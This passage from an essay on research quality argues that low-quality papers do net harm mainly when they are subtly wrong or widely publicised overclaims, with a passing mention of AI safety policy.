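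Counting the research hours a paper saves or wastes leaves out some of its most serious effects. A policy based on a false reassurance could do damage that no amount of saved research time could offset, and an accurate warning could do as much good. The count also leaves out lost credibility, lower standards, what the authors learned from writing the paper, and the time they spent on it, which they might have used for something better. It weights everyone's time equally, although an hour of a leading expert's time may be worth far more to the field than an hour of a student's.

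### Which papers the claim fits

The evidence doesn't support the claim that the average weak paper does net harm. Most weak papers probably do little good or harm, and modest changes to the estimates are enough to turn a net benefit into a net harm or the reverse. A weak paper that describes its work accurately may well be worth publishing, especially if it reports a failed experiment or helps the author improve.

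The claim that low-quality papers do more harm than good is more convincing for papers that look sound but contain an important mistake that takes a lot of effort to detect. They can lead competent people to waste months of work, and the citation studies suggest that refuting them would only partly solve the problem. Obvious nonsense does much less harm per paper, though a large enough volume of it could still make good work hard to find.

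The argument that low-quality papers do more harm than good is most convincing for widely publicised overclaims. Publicity brings in readers who can't check the result or use it in their own research, and it can spread the mistake to policymakers. Even then, the harm depends on the claim being wrong in a way that matters to them, and nobody in AI safety has yet traced such harm from a paper to a decision.
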